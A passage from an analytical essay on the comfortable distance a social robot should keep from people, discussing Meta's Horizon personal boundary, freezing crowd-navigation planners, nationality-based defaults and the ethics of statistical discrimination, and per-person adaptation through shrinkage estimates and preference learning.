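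The designer also usually knows something about people's preferences. Suppose the running example's mean is uncertain by about 20 cm (one standard deviation). Adding this uncertainty to the differences between people raises the overall standard deviation from 33.9 to 39.4 cm and moves the distance with the least expected discomfort from 145 to 149 cm. Uncertainty therefore justifies some extra distance, but 4 cm is far less than the 57 cm that the no-intrusion rule adds. The ability to come closer later is a better reason for a robot to start far back.

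### Meta's personal boundary

In February 2022, Meta introduced a cautious default in Horizon Worlds and Horizon Venues, two virtual worlds where people meet as avatars. *Introducing a Personal Boundary for Horizon Worlds and Venues* (Sharma, 2022) announced an invisible boundary that would keep avatars almost 4 feet (122 cm) apart. The system stopped the forward movement of anyone who tried to cross it. The boundary was always on, partly because Meta hoped it would help establish norms of behaviour in a new medium.

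Meta added the personal boundary to prevent harassment, where the case for treating intrusion as a wrong is strongest. According to Engadget's *Meta adds 'personal boundaries' to Horizon Worlds and Venues to fight harassment*, avatars could still move past each other, so nobody could use the boundary to trap another user in a corner or doorway.

Four feet is almost exactly the mean in the running example, so it would be a poor no-intrusion distance for a robot. But Meta's boundary is a minimum. Users who want more room from a stranger can step back, so the boundary restricts only those who want to be closer. At first these included friends, who had to stretch out their arms to high-five each other.

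Less than six weeks later, Meta made the boundary adjustable. In Horizon Worlds it stayed on by default between people who didn't follow each other, but users could turn it on for everyone or turn it off. When two people with different settings meet, the stricter setting applies. This is a no-intrusion rule for each pair, and it can keep apart many people who would rather be close. If one user in five turned the boundary on for everyone, it would separate 36% of randomly matched pairs of friends.

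In December 2023 Meta changed the barrier again to make high fives easier. According to Meta's *Understand the personal boundary setting in worlds*, children aged 10 to 12 must now keep the boundary on, while teenagers can change the setting unless a parent locks it. Even with the boundary off, two avatars can't stand in the same place.

Sharma attributes the changes to feedback from users but gives no figures on harassment or comfort before and after them. The case is good evidence that a fixed boundary got in the way of contact that people wanted, but it provides little evidence of how much harassment the boundary prevented. The setting may also matter to fewer people in future. Luna (2026) reports in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* that Meta decided in March 2026 to drop Horizon Worlds from its headsets, then partly reversed the decision within days.

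### Robots that freeze

A physical robot has to find a way around people, and too much caution can stop it altogether. The roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) quotes their definition, in which once the surroundings become complex enough, "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe". The robot then stops or makes needless detours.

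Trautman's doctoral thesis shows that predicting people's movements better isn't enough to solve the problem. Suppose several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, and it can predict exactly where each would go if it weren't there. It still finds no gap, although the people would gladly make one. Pedestrians get through crowds by adjusting to each other, and a robot that treats them as moving obstacles can't rely on them to make room.

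Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to travel 6 m through the crowd. They completed 488 runs with several planners and with human operators. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

One planner moved only straight ahead and rejected any speed with an unsafe risk of collision. It was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin out. A second planner could move in any direction but didn't account for people making room. It was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, often because it crept along the walls to avoid people and couldn't steer precisely enough. A planner that expected people to cooperate was unsafe in 19% of its 108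 runs.

So making the robot avoid people above all else made it less safe while it was moving, and it was useless once it stopped. A motionless robot also confuses people, because they can't tell whether it is waiting for them or switched off. However, an operator always walked within a few metres of the robot in the cafeteria, which probably affected the crowd, and even the cooperative planner failed far too often for everyday use.

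These planners were trying to avoid collisions, which requires much less room than comfort does. A robot that had to stay 202 cm from everybody would need a clear circle of almost 13 square metres. At 0.55 people per square metre, a circle that size contains seven people on average. Even at 0.1 people per square metre, if people stand at random, only about 28% of the places in a hall would be far enough from everyone, or 44% with the minimax distance of 162 cm. A museum robot could keep a cautious distance from the visitor it is talking to, but not from every bystander.

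Sun and colleagues argue that robots are also overcautious in sparse crowds when they incorrectly predict how willing people are to share space. They simulate a robot and a pedestrian meeting at a door wide enough for both. A robot that predicts the pedestrian will leave no room swerves needlessly, while one that predicts both will adjust as they get closer passes through at the same time as the pedestrian.

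Walls, like people, can block a robot that must keep a fixed distance. In an experiment described in *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026), a four-legged robot that had to stay 0.8 m from every obstacle could not enter any of the narrow passages and got stuck. It got through when it used an ellipse fitted to its long body instead of the fixed distance.

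Recent work suggests that a robot should be less strict about keeping its distance as a crowd gets denser. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, simulated a robot crossing a 3 m by 3 m area and trained it with and without a penalty for entering the two closest of Hall's zones. With 21 pedestrians, more than in training, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 86.4% of runs with a penalty that shrank as more people surrounded it, compared with 80.4% with a constant penalty and 79.6% with none. A standard rule-based planner succeeded in 74.8% of runs and froze more often, even though it was given everyone's exact position.

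The advantage of the shrinking penalty is modest, given that results with the other two versions varied by about 7 points between training runs. The pedestrians were also simulated, so the results don't show whether people would feel crowded. Freezing remains a problem too. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists several ways to reduce it, all of which depend on predicting people reliably and balancing safety against progress.

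## Setting a distance by nationality or other group

Unlike a single distance or a cautious default, a group default takes into account one fact about the visitor, such as nationality. The designer measures comfortable distances in each group and stores one distance per group. When a visitor appears, the software assigns the visitor to a group and stops the robot at that group's distance.

In the running example, the groups are the German and Japanese students. The newsvendor formula applies to each group as it did to the whole population, so the robot should stop at the 75th percentile of the visitor's group. That is about 130 cm for Germans and 156 cm for Japanese, instead of 145 cm for everyone.

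### What nationality adds

If the robot knows every visitor's nationality for certain, average discomfort falls from about 19.7 points to 17.8.

| Average discomfort | Robot at 145 cm | At own group's distance | At the other group's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| German students | 18.8 | 16.6 | 22.2 |
| Japanese students | 20.1 | 18.9 | 26.1 |

(The single bell curve behind the figure of 19.7 is slightly wider than the two groups combined. Calculated from the two groups directly, the starting point is just under 19.5, and the gain is smaller still.)

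Moving the robot from the mean to the 75th percentile saved almost 5 points without any information about anybody. Nationality saves less than 2.

The gain is small because average discomfort depends on how much people's preferred distances vary. If those distances follow a bell curve and discomfort rises at the Mainz slopes, the best single distance leaves an average discomfort of 0.58 times the standard deviation. (The figure 0.58 is the sum of the slopes, 1.81, times 0.32, the height of the standard bell curve at its 75th percentile.) A group default therefore helps only to the extent that preferences vary less within groups than overall. If group membership explains a share *R* of the variance, the standard deviation within groups is √(1 − *R*) times the overall one, and average discomfort falls by the fraction 1 − √(1 − *R*).

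Nationality explained 14% of the variance among the students, so by the formula, setting distances by nationality would reduce discomfort by 7%. For the 42 countries, where the rough figure is 11%, the reduction would be 6%. A grouping would have to explain 75% of the variance to halve discomfort. Even in a museum where half the visitors were Romanian and half Argentinian, the two ends of the survey's range, separate distances would reduce discomfort by only about a fifth. Separate distances for women and men would reduce it by about a tenth of one percent.

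Setting the distance by nationality also makes many students less comfortable, which the small average doesn't show. When the robot moves back from 145 to 156 cm for Japanese students, about 66% of them become less comfortable, by up to 5 points, while the others gain up to 15. When it moves forward for German students, about 21% become less comfortable, some by 21 points. Altogether, about 44% of the students would be more comfortable if the robot ignored their nationality.

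All this assumes that the robot never mistakes anyone's nationality. The harm from a wrong guess is larger than the benefit from a correct one, as the last column of the table shows, so a robot that guesses has to be right about 74% of the time to do as well as it would with a single distance. A designer who expects errors can move the two distances closer together, which reduces both the harm from wrong guesses and the benefit from correct ones.

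### Robots matched to culture

Some evidence suggests that people appreciate others who follow their culture's manners. Sicorello and colleagues cite an experiment by Collett (1971), who trained Englishmen in presumed Arab nonverbal behaviour, including standing close, facing the other person and keeping eye contact. After a brief conversation, Arab raters viewed them more favourably than untrained Englishmen. But the training changed several behaviours at once, so the result can't show how much distance contributed.

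Eresha and colleagues tested the idea with robots in 2013. They asked 12 Arab and 12 German participants to imagine a conversation with two Nao humanoid robots, each 56 cm tall. Each participant placed one robot near the other and then chose where to stand. The Arabs stood 66 cm from the robots on average and the Germans 86 cm, with standard deviations of 20 and 26 cm. Hall would have predicted the direction of this difference. But if the distances in each group follow a bell curve, a random Arab participant would stand farther away than a random German one about 27% of the time.

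When participants placed two robots in conversation with each other, both groups left about 40 cm between them. So people did not simply apply their own culture's distance to the robots.

In a second experiment, with mostly the same people, the robots approached the participants. They stopped at 65 cm in one run (the Arab setting) and 85 cm in the other (the German setting), and participants said which they preferred. Each group split evenly between the two, so matching the robots to the participants' culture did no better than choosing a setting at random.

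Eresha and colleagues also looked at only the participants who had noticed the difference in distance. Five of six Arabs preferred the Arab setting. Of seven Germans, four preferred the German setting, two the Arab one, and one neither. Nine of the twelve people with a preference therefore chose their own group's setting, and chance alone would produce at least nine about 7% of the time. Selecting only those who noticed is also a problem. If six of the twelve Arabs preferred the Arab setting and five of those had noticed the difference, only one of the six Arabs left out preferred it, an equally strong tendency in the opposite direction.

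The robots spoke gibberish, their face detection sometimes failed, and two Germans thought the robots were planning to attack them. These distractions made it hard to detect an effect of culture, and a better-run experiment might find one. But a personal trait, negative attitudes towards robots, did predict the choice. On a questionnaire measuring these attitudes, people who chose the closer setting averaged 2.75 and people who chose the farther one averaged 3.68, whatever their culture. The two cultural groups had almost identical averages.

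Joosse and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Differences in How an Engagement-Seeking Robot Should Approach a Group of People*, surveyed 181 people online in China, the United States and Argentina about how appropriate it was for a robot to approach a small group in various ways. Participants in all three countries preferred the robot to stay out of people's intimate zone. Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than Americans did, while Argentinians answered much like Americans. Neither result fits Hall's division. Nobody in the survey met the robot, so the ranking could change again in person. Still, a designer who had set a robot's distance for China from the distances people keep with each other might have adjusted it in the wrong direction.

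Hussain, Bhura and colleagues (2026), in *S.E.A.G.R*, built a prototype greeting robot for conferences that scans a visitor's badge, looks up the nationality the visitor gave at registration, and selects a greeting, such as a bow for Japan or a spoken greeting for the United Arab Emirates. The robot uses the same distance limits for everyone, greeting people between 0.5 and 2.5 m away and stepping back from anyone closer. Varying the greeting but not the distance makes sense because greetings come in distinct conventional forms that can be listed in a table, whereas distances vary continuously within a country and overlap with those of other countries.

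Hussain and colleagues have not yet tested the robot with users, and they warn that a machine performing a bow or a namaste may seem patronising. They also say badges would not work in a museum, and suggest that the robot start with a neutral greeting, then adapt to the visitor's response.

None of these projects compared a culture-matched distance with one adjusted to the individual. Eresha and colleagues could easily have done so, because most participants in their second experiment had already chosen a distance in the first, and the robots could have stopped at that distance in a third run. Without such a comparison, even a clear preference for the matched setting would show only that adjusting for culture is better than not adjusting at all. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes how the field has since moved from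 cataloguing the factors that influence distance to helping robots respond to gaze, gestures and changes of posture as they happen.

### How the lookup fails

Even a correct group average is a poor guide to one person's preference. A random German student wants more space than a random Japanese student 29% of the time, and measuring the averages more accurately would not change that.

The robot may also put a visitor in the wrong group. In their experiment, Sicorello and colleagues asked the students to guess the nationality of the faces they had approached. One face was a composite of five Japanese women, but 40% of the students in Kyoto took her for Chinese and only 33% for Japanese. For the other three East Asian faces, also made from photographs of Japanese people, 80 to 90% guessed correctly, but "Japanese" is a safe guess in Kyoto. A museum robot would have to distinguish Japanese visitors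 from Chinese, Korean and many others without a safe default guess.

The robot can infer something about a person's ancestry from their face, but not where they grew up. A woman born in Mainz to Japanese parents may have learned what distance is comfortable from German classmates. Language is a somewhat better clue because it reflects experience, but people from Madrid and Buenos Aires both speak Spanish, and many visitors will speak English to the robot whatever their first language is.

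For migrants and people of mixed background, a correct nationality may still lead to the wrong distance. Sicorello and colleagues excluded most such people by requiring participants and their parents to be nationals of the country, to speak its language as their first, and never to have lived abroad for more than a year at a time. These criteria are sensible for finding a cultural difference, but they probably make the groups more distinct than those a museum would meet, which would make the gain of 2 points too optimistic.

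Broad labels cause a similar problem. The experiment with the Nao robots treated Arab participants as one group, and they stood close. Yet people in Saudi Arabia gave one of the longest distances in the survey of 42 countries. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (2021), a survey of 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, found that preferences about robots' roles, abilities and appearance differed even between countries with similar cultural backgrounds. The survey did not cover distance, but it gives little reason to expect the same preferred distance across Arab countries. Smaller groups would fit better, but each would have fewer measurements.

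Common knowledge is a risky substitute for measurements, because stereotypes about a group can differ between countries. The German students expected East Asians to stand too far away, while the Japanese students expected East Asians to stand too close, even though the Japanese students had themselves stopped farther from the pictures than the Germans did. German and Japanese designers who relied on these stereotypes would set quite different distances for the same group.

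Finally, a group's distance depends on who is approaching. Countries' rankings for strangers carry over only partly to friends, so a table of distances by country made for a guide robot would be wrong for a household robot that people had known for a year. The other person's culture may matter too. In the virtual-world study by Hasler and Friedman, mixed pairs of East Asians and Europeans stood about as far apart as pairs of Europeans did. Perhaps East Asians come closer when they talk to Europeans, or the Europeans move closer to them. So a Japanese visitor may expect a robot in a German museum to keep a different distance than the visitor usually keeps in Kyoto.

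### The objection to judging people by their group

Philosophers call this kind of rule statistical discrimination. In *Statistical Discrimination*, Lever (2016) defines it as using statistical inferences about people's groups as grounds for treating them differently. One of her examples is a firm that turns away younger women because it assumes they will one day have a baby and need time off. An ambitious applicant who has never considered leaving a job might protest, in the words of *Differences That Make a Difference*, "Don't judge me by my group!"

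Her protest stands even if the statistic is true. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, discusses a Philadelphia lunch counter that in 1965 refused to serve anyone who looked queer, because the management thought young queer customers were troublemakers. A gay rights group, the Janus Society, handed out leaflets asking for concern with "the worth of an individual". Beeghly points out that the complaint would stand even if those customers had been rowdier on average, because the well-behaved ones would still have been refused service for other people's conduct. The philosopher Lawrence Blum goes further and holds that all stereotyping has the fault of failing to see people as individuals.

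Frederick Schauer, Richard Arneson and Michael Levin argue that there is no general duty to avoid judging people by their group. Every prediction about a person relies on what similar people, or the same person on other occasions, have done. A robot that adapts to individuals also generalises, since it treats a visitor's step backwards as evidence of what that visitor will want a minute later. Beeghly gives the example of a lost five-year-old in a supermarket who sees someone in a uniform and expects help. The child is judging a stranger by apparent group membership, but it would be absurd to say she wrongs anyone.

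This reply succeeds against Blum's sweeping claim, but it shows only that generalising is sometimes acceptable. It doesn't explain how the case of the child differs from that of the lunch counter.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen answers that we treat someone as an individual when we use all the relevant information reasonably available to us, including statistics. The child could judge only by the uniform, while the staff could have watched how a customer behaved. By this test, a robot may use nationality on its first approach if it knows nothing else about the visitor, but not after the visitor has stepped back. Beeghly objects that the test applies equally to a cup. Someone who ignores available information about a cup makes a mistake but doesn't wrong the cup, so the test doesn't explain why people have a claim to better treatment.

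### Eidelson's account

The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, tries to supply the missing explanation by separating two meanings of "treating people as individuals." In a thin sense, it means deciding case by case, as a good football manager does with training plans. This is often more accurate, but it applies equally to dogs. In the sense that matters morally, it means respecting people as autonomous, or able to shape their own lives.

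That respect has two parts. The character condition requires us to give reasonable weight to evidence of how someone has used their autonomy to shape their life, when it is relevant and reasonably available. The agency condition requires us to predict people's choices without disparaging their capacity to make them. Neither condition forbids using statistics. *Treating People as Individuals* (Eidelson, 2013) had already argued that the duty does not rule out generalising from experience, and that respect never requires anyone to ignore true and relevant facts. Respect can even require attention to a person's group. If visitors from one country were less willing to step back from a robot that crowded them, a robot that ignored this would mistake their standing still for contentment.

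Under Eidelson's conditions, the museum robot may use most group defaults when it first approaches a visitor. People keep their distances largely without thinking, so a preference for 90 or 150 cm is rarely part of how someone has chosen to live. An exception might be an emigrant who has deliberately adopted the manners of a new country, if the robot still sets its distance by their passport. A robot that kept to the default distance after a visitor had moved closer would be harder to defend, because it would treat nationality as settling what the visitor may want.

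Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, doubt that treating people as individuals is a matter of respecting their autonomy. Wrongfully locking someone up disregards their autonomy, but it would be odd to complain that it disregards their individuality. They propose that we owe people attention to their agency, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions behind what they do. On this account, judging people by a social category such as race or sex, without evidence of their agency, fails to treat them as individuals. This fits the case of the stubborn robot better than Eidelson's account does, because a step forward reveals little about the life someone has chosen but clearly shows what they want now. It also makes the first approach harder to defend, since the robot there has only the category to go on, though it is hard to believe that 11 cm of extra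 space wrongs anybody.

Beeghly raises a different objection. She imagines a bigot who passes a protest on a bus and silently judges the protesters to be degenerates. He can't get off to learn more about them, and he may believe that they freely chose their conduct, so he can satisfy both of Eidelson's conditions, yet he clearly wrongs them. She concludes that failing to treat people as individuals is at most one wrong among several, and that its force depends on other values such as respect. Likewise, a designer who sets a long distance for one nationality out of contempt does wrong even if the robot has no better information about its visitors.

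Eidelson also recognises that an act can insult people because of how their society conventionally interprets it, even if nothing else is wrong with it. This kind of disrespect seems to me the more serious problem for a museum.

Visitors can't see the robot's table of distances, so they notice only that it stops farther from people who look East Asian than from everyone else. In many places that looks like avoidance. It is insulting even if the statistic behind it is accurate, and a gain of less than 2 points is too small to justify much insult.

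### When a group default is defensible

The easiest approach is to set the default by location. A company can ship its robots with a setting of 130 cm in Germany and 156 cm in Japan. If local visitors resemble the students, this gives the full benefit of a group default without requiring the robot to classify anyone. Everyone in the same hall gets the same distance, so nobody is singled out. The method works less well in a museum full of tourists, where a designer might most want to use nationality.

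Within one hall, a group default is easier to defend when visitors have declared the group themselves. For example, a museum could adjust the robot's distance by a few centimetres according to the language a visitor chose for the audio guide. But if the museum can ask visitors one question at the ticket desk, it should consider asking whether they would like the robot to keep its distance, instead of where they are from. That question is no harder to answer, and in the experiment with the Nao robots, attitudes towards robots predicted people's choices when culture did not.

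The differences between groups must also be large compared with the variation within them, and the designer needs measurements made with the robot, because the ranking of countries by preferred distance can reverse when a robot replaces a person. Sex fails this test wherever researchers have studied it on a large scale. A practical need may pass more easily than nationality. For instance, visitors who ask for a hearing loop have a direct reason to want the robot closer.

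Above all, the visitor must be able to correct the distance easily. If the robot adjusts when the visitor steps forward or back, a wrong first guess based on the visitor's group causes only a few seconds of mild discomfort, because the robot soon relies on the visitor's own behaviour instead. A right guess also helps for only a few seconds, so the better a robot is at responding to individuals, the less it gains from knowing their nationality.

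## Adapting to each person

A visitor stepping back from the museum robot is better evidence of the distance they prefer than their nationality is. In the running example, one clear answer from each visitor would reduce average discomfort from 19.7 points to about 7, whereas knowing everyone's nationality would reduce it by less than 2 points. Most signals are much less clear, and a robot that relies on a poor one can do worse than a robot that treats everybody alike.

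### From the first approach to the reset

The robot first needs a starting value, and the obvious choice is 145 cm, the best single distance. If visitors can easily call the robot closer, the minimax distance of 162 cm may be better. It raises average discomfort slightly for a few seconds, but halves the share of visitors whom the robot crowds. If visitors have declared their nationality, the robot could use it to shift the starting value by a few centimetres.

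To adapt to each person, the robot needs a signal of the distance they prefer. Visitors can tell it directly by answering a question or choosing a setting in advance. They can also signal it indirectly by stepping back or forward or looking uneasy, but people also step back to let a pushchair pass and step forward because they can't hear.

After each signal, the robot updates its estimate of what this person wants. It should change the estimate more when the signal is more reliable.

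The update also needs limits that no signal can change. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping physical safety as a fixed constraint, separate from the chance that a person will stop the robot and from milder discomfort. This separation matters even more for robots that touch people, because a robot that learns the wrong preference could push someone too hard. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), for example, describes a controller that can press with 5 newtons of force, gentle enough to hold a balloon, or with 15.

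Finally, the robot should delete the preferred distance it stored for a visitor when the visitor leaves or asks it to. For people it meets every day, it should give older answers less weight.

*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype with most of these parts. People can ask for more room in ordinary language. A language model turns the request into a written rule tied to the type of room, the lighting and whether people are present. A second model converts the rules into weights for the navigation software. Users can read and edit the rules, but they can't change the robot's objectives of reaching its goal and avoiding collisions.

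### How much to trust one signal

Suppose the robot has observed a visitor *n* times. It could use the average observation, which contains errors, or the population mean, which ignores the visitor. Shrinkage combines them:

estimate = *w* × average observation + (1 − *w*) × population mean

Let *P* be the variance of preferred distances in the population and *N* the variance of the error in one observation. If the errors are random and unrelated to what the visitor wants, the variance of the estimate's error is

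(1 − *w*)² × *P* + *w*² × *N*/*n*

The first term grows as the robot ignores the visitor, and the second grows as it trusts the observations. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives (1 − *w*) × *P* = *w* × *N*/*n*, so the best weight is

*w* = *P* / (*P* + *N*/*n*)

In the running example *P* is 33.9², or about 1,149. Take 12 cm as the typical error of a direct answer, in line with the 10 to 15 cm by which people's stopping distances vary between attempts. One such answer gets a weight of 1,149 / (1,149 + 144), or about 0.89. An indirect signal with an error of 40 cm gets only 0.42. (The 40 cm is an assumption. Nobody has measured how accurately a visitor's steps or glances reveal a preferred distance.)

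The robot should stop a little farther away than the estimate, because standing too close is still worse than standing too far away. The extra distance should be about two thirds of the remaining error, according to the newsvendor formula. For a visitor who says 90 cm, the estimate is 94 cm and the robot stops at 101 cm. If the robot has only inferred 90 cm from an indirect signal, the estimate is 109 cm and it stops at 126 cm.

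| What the robot has observed | Average discomfort, taken at face value | Average discomfort, with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (145 cm for everyone) | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| one direct answer | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| one indirect signal | 23.2 | 15.0 |
| four indirect signals | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| eleven indirect signals | 7.0 | 6.6 |

Both columns include the extra margin. Shrinkage makes little difference for a direct answer, but it determines whether an indirect signal is worth using. Without shrinkage, a signal does worse than using one distance for everyone whenever its typical error exceeds 33.9 cm, the spread of the population.

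The designer has to know roughly how noisy the signal is. A robot that treats an indirect signal as a direct answer averages 23 points, so shrinkage gives no protection when the weight on the signal is too high. The opposite mistake is milder. A robot that gives direct answers the low weight meant for indirect signals averages 12 points, which is still much better than using a single distance.

Shrinkage also favours people with typical preferences. For a visitor who wants 202 cm, indirect signals would lead the robot to stop at about 173 cm on average, nearly 30 cm too close. That is better than 145 cm, but people with unusual preferences would regularly get less than they want. A simple remedy is for the robot to grant any explicit request for more space in full and shrink only the preferences it infers.

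Because visitors can't be expected to name a distance in centimetres, the museum could paint a mark 123 cm from a post and ask them whether they would want a stranger closer or farther away than that. The robot would then stop at 112 cm for those who say closer and 161 cm for the others. If everyone answered accurately, average discomfort would fall to about 11.5 points, a reduction four times as large as the one from knowing each visitor's nationality.

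### Early robots that adjusted their distance

Robots have been adjusting to individuals for almost twenty years. In *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction* (2008), Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues wanted a robot to make the adjustments that two people make to each other without thinking. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries variations of its behaviour and keeps those that score higher. The score was based on how much people looked at the robot's face and how much they moved away. In a pilot with 12 people, the robot seemed to adapt to individual preferences. But it adjusted its gaze, speed and timing as well as its distance, so a participant who looked away might have been reacting to any of them.

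Adapting would be easier if the robot could predict a person's preferred distance from their personality. Syrdal, Koay and colleagues tested this in *A personalized robot companion?* (2007) with 33 staff and students in the living room of a house used for robot research. A robot approached from the front or from one side, and participants pressed a button when they didn't want it any closer. The button stopped the robot in half of the trials, but in the others it only recorded the press and the robot kept coming.

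None of the five measured personality traits predicted preferred distance overall, nor did age or computer experience. Extraverts let the robot come closer than introverts when the button worked, but the difference was much smaller when it didn't. People low in conscientiousness also let it come closer when they had control. With so many traits and conditions tested on so few people, either result could be due to chance. If the results are real, they suggest that some people's preferred distance depends on whether they can stop the robot, which a questionnaire about distance alone would not reveal.

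*Living with Robots* (Koay, Syrdal and colleagues, 2007) describes a longer, five-week study with twelve of the same participants. Their preferred distances had not changed detectably by the second week, but in the fifth, after regular sessions, they let the robots come significantly closer. A distance learned on the first day would have become too cautious within about a month.

In *Learning Proxemics for Personalized Human-Robot Social Interaction*, Patompak, Jeong and colleagues (2019) gave each person two boundaries: a private area that the robot should stay out of, and a wider area beyond which conversation is difficult. The robot estimated both from the person's sex and how well the person knew the robot, then adjusted the estimates based on the person's reactions. In simulations with three to five people, the error in its map of these areas fell to zero. This result is less impressive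 because the simulated people followed the same kind of model that the robot was fitting.

They also tried the method on five real people, who told a Pepper robot aloud whether its distance suited them. The robot started too far from four of them and too close to the fifth, and ended between the two boundaries for all five. This shows that spoken answers can work, but only the simulations included a comparison with a robot that didn't learn.

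The robot in *Online Learning to Approach a Person with No Regret* (Ahn, Oh and colleagues, 2018) maps how comfortable each approach is for one person and estimates the uncertainty in each part of the map. The method comes with a mathematical guarantee of "no regret", which means that the average loss per encounter, compared with always making the best approach, shrinks towards zero as encounters accumulate. This guarantee is useful for a household robot that meets the same person many times, but of little use to a tourist who meets the robot once.

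### Reading discomfort from the eyes

A robot that could detect discomfort directly would not have to ask about it. In the December 2025 experiment, the 19 people who chatted with the humanoid Ameca wore eye-tracking glasses. Kushina and colleagues trained several programs to predict from the recordings whether a person was comfortable, meaning a rating of at least 8 out of 10. They tested each program on people whose data had not been used to train it. The best was a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple thresholds. The most important threshold was for the smallest size the pupil reached.

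The tree's F1 score, which combines the share of comfortable cases it found with the share of its "comfortable" answers that were right, was 0.73 out of 1. The published figures are consistent with 51 correct answers out of 76, but a program that always answered "comfortable" would have been right 49 times and had an F1 score of 0.78. The tree also recognised comfort better than discomfort, although missing discomfort is the more harmful mistake. A robot could therefore make little use of its predictions yet, and few museum visitors would agree to wear the glasses.

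Another problem is that pupil size can fail to reflect discomfort. In a September 2026 study, Gao and colleagues had people stop an approaching humanoid robot. Peak pupil size was 10 to 13% larger in a narrow room than in a wide one, a difference that did not show up in the stopping distances. But when the robot stretched its arms forward instead of keeping them down, comfort fell by more than a point on a seven-point scale, while pupil size stayed about the same or decreased slightly. A robot that treated large pupils as a sign of discomfort would therefore have responded to the narrow room but not to the discomfort caused by its arms.

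Pupils also widen with attention and mental effort, so Gao and colleagues don't treat them as a direct measure of how safe people feel. Their proposal uses percentiles of the distances at which the whole group stopped the robot, and leaves adaptation to individuals for future work. It does suggest that a bad approach can also be corrected by changing something other than distance. They estimate that at 1.47 m, lowering the robot's arms would cut the chance that a person stops it from 20% to about 4%.

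### Learning from other people's answers

A robot can learn how much distance a person prefers by asking one question. If it must also choose its speed, volume, gaze and side of approach, asking about each would be tedious, but it can infer some of these preferences from other people's answers.

Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, apply the method shops use to recommend films. If two people have rated the same robot actions similarly, one person's rating of a new scene helps to predict the other's. The study used 9,238 ratings of household scenes from 444 people, about 21 each, and 9,280 ratings of robot navigation from only 12 people. Models consistently predicted individual ratings better with this method than without it. When little is known about a person, the prediction relies more on the scene itself, which serves much the same purpose as shrinkage.

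*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, October 2026) presented a method that learns shared directions of preference from a crowd. The method turns each recorded robot movement into a list of numbers. For every pair of movements that someone compared, it subtracts the rejected movement's numbers from the preferred one's. A standard statistical technique then finds the main directions in which these differences vary. For a museum robot, one direction might run from close, quick and talkative to distant, slow and quiet. A new user compares a few pairs of movements, and those choices determine the mix of directions that describes that user.

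In a simulated reaching task, the method predicted about 93% of users' choices, compared with 55% for a model that assumed everyone wanted the same thing. After 30 comparisons, it predicted at least 94% of the choices of users whose goals weren't in the training data. The users were simulated, though, and each had a single goal. Real people's preferences are more complicated, and the experiments didn't test preferences about distance.

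The method was also better at predicting people's choices than at acting on them. In a simulated kitchen with four possible tasks, it predicted 78% of choices when it knew which answers came from the same person and 72% when the data were anonymous. But the robot completed the user's preferred task 66% of the time when answers were linked by person and only 5% of the time when they were anonymous. Anonymizing data to protect the people who supply it can therefore reduce the robot's success much more than it reduces prediction accuracy.

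Models of comfortable distance still commonly describe whole groups. *Learning Human–Robot Proxemics Models from Experimental Data* (2025) uses data on where 40 people walked around one another to derive a robot's avoidance distances, and notes that a model for each individual would be possible "given sufficient data".

### How adaptation goes wrong

Adaptation can't improve the first seconds of a first encounter. Suppose a visitor corrects the robot after 10 seconds, and discomfort falls from 19.7 points to 6.6. If the conversation lasts a minute, average discomfort is (10 × 19.7 + 50 × 6.6) / 60, or about 9 points. If it lasts 15 seconds, the average is about 15 points, and most of the benefit is lost. In a museum, attendants who meet the robot every day would therefore rate it higher than one-time visitors would.

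A robot that learns only from people's reactions may also have to intrude on them to learn. If it moves forward until the visitor flinches, it has already come too close. At 0.4 m per second, the speed of the robot that Gao and colleagues used, a reaction time of half a second adds 20 cm of intrusion, or 27 points of discomfort. If a robot has this problem, people step back mostly in their first few encounters with it, so newcomers put up with discomfort so that regulars can be comfortable. The robot can learn with less discomfort by starting far away and offering to come closer, because each centimetre too far causes about a third as much discomfort as each centimetre too close.

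Silence is harder to interpret. If the robot comes 5 cm closer each time a visitor doesn't object, someone too polite to object will find it closer at every meeting until it reaches its fixed limit. More data don't help, because averaging reduces random errors but not a consistent bias. If politeness makes every reading 30 cm too short, then after 100 readings the formula gives them a weight of almost 0.99, and the robot's estimate is also about 30 cm too short. In the experiment with Pepper, Patompak and colleagues took a weak response to mean that the robot was too far away, so they would also have underestimated a shy person's comfortable distance.

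The safest policy is for the robot to treat silence as no information. A museum can check whether politeness is distorting the robot's estimates by comparing them with visitors' anonymous answers afterwards. Politeness seems to have hardly affected the Mainz ratings, but an experimenter had asked those students to judge the distance, and a visitor whom nobody has asked may well keep quiet.

Preferences also change. If people's preferences typically move by 20 cm in a year, the error variance of a year-old answer with an original error of 12 cm rises from 144 to 544, and its weight falls from 0.89 to 0.68. The robot can make this adjustment automatically. A change that affects everyone, such as the pandemic, is more serious because it also makes the population mean wrong, and shrinkage pulls every estimate towards that mean. Corrections that suddenly start to go in the same direction are a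 sign of such a change. Changes of situation are more frequent and easier to miss. For example, a distance learned in an empty gallery may be wrong at a crowded opening an hour later.

### Settings that few people change

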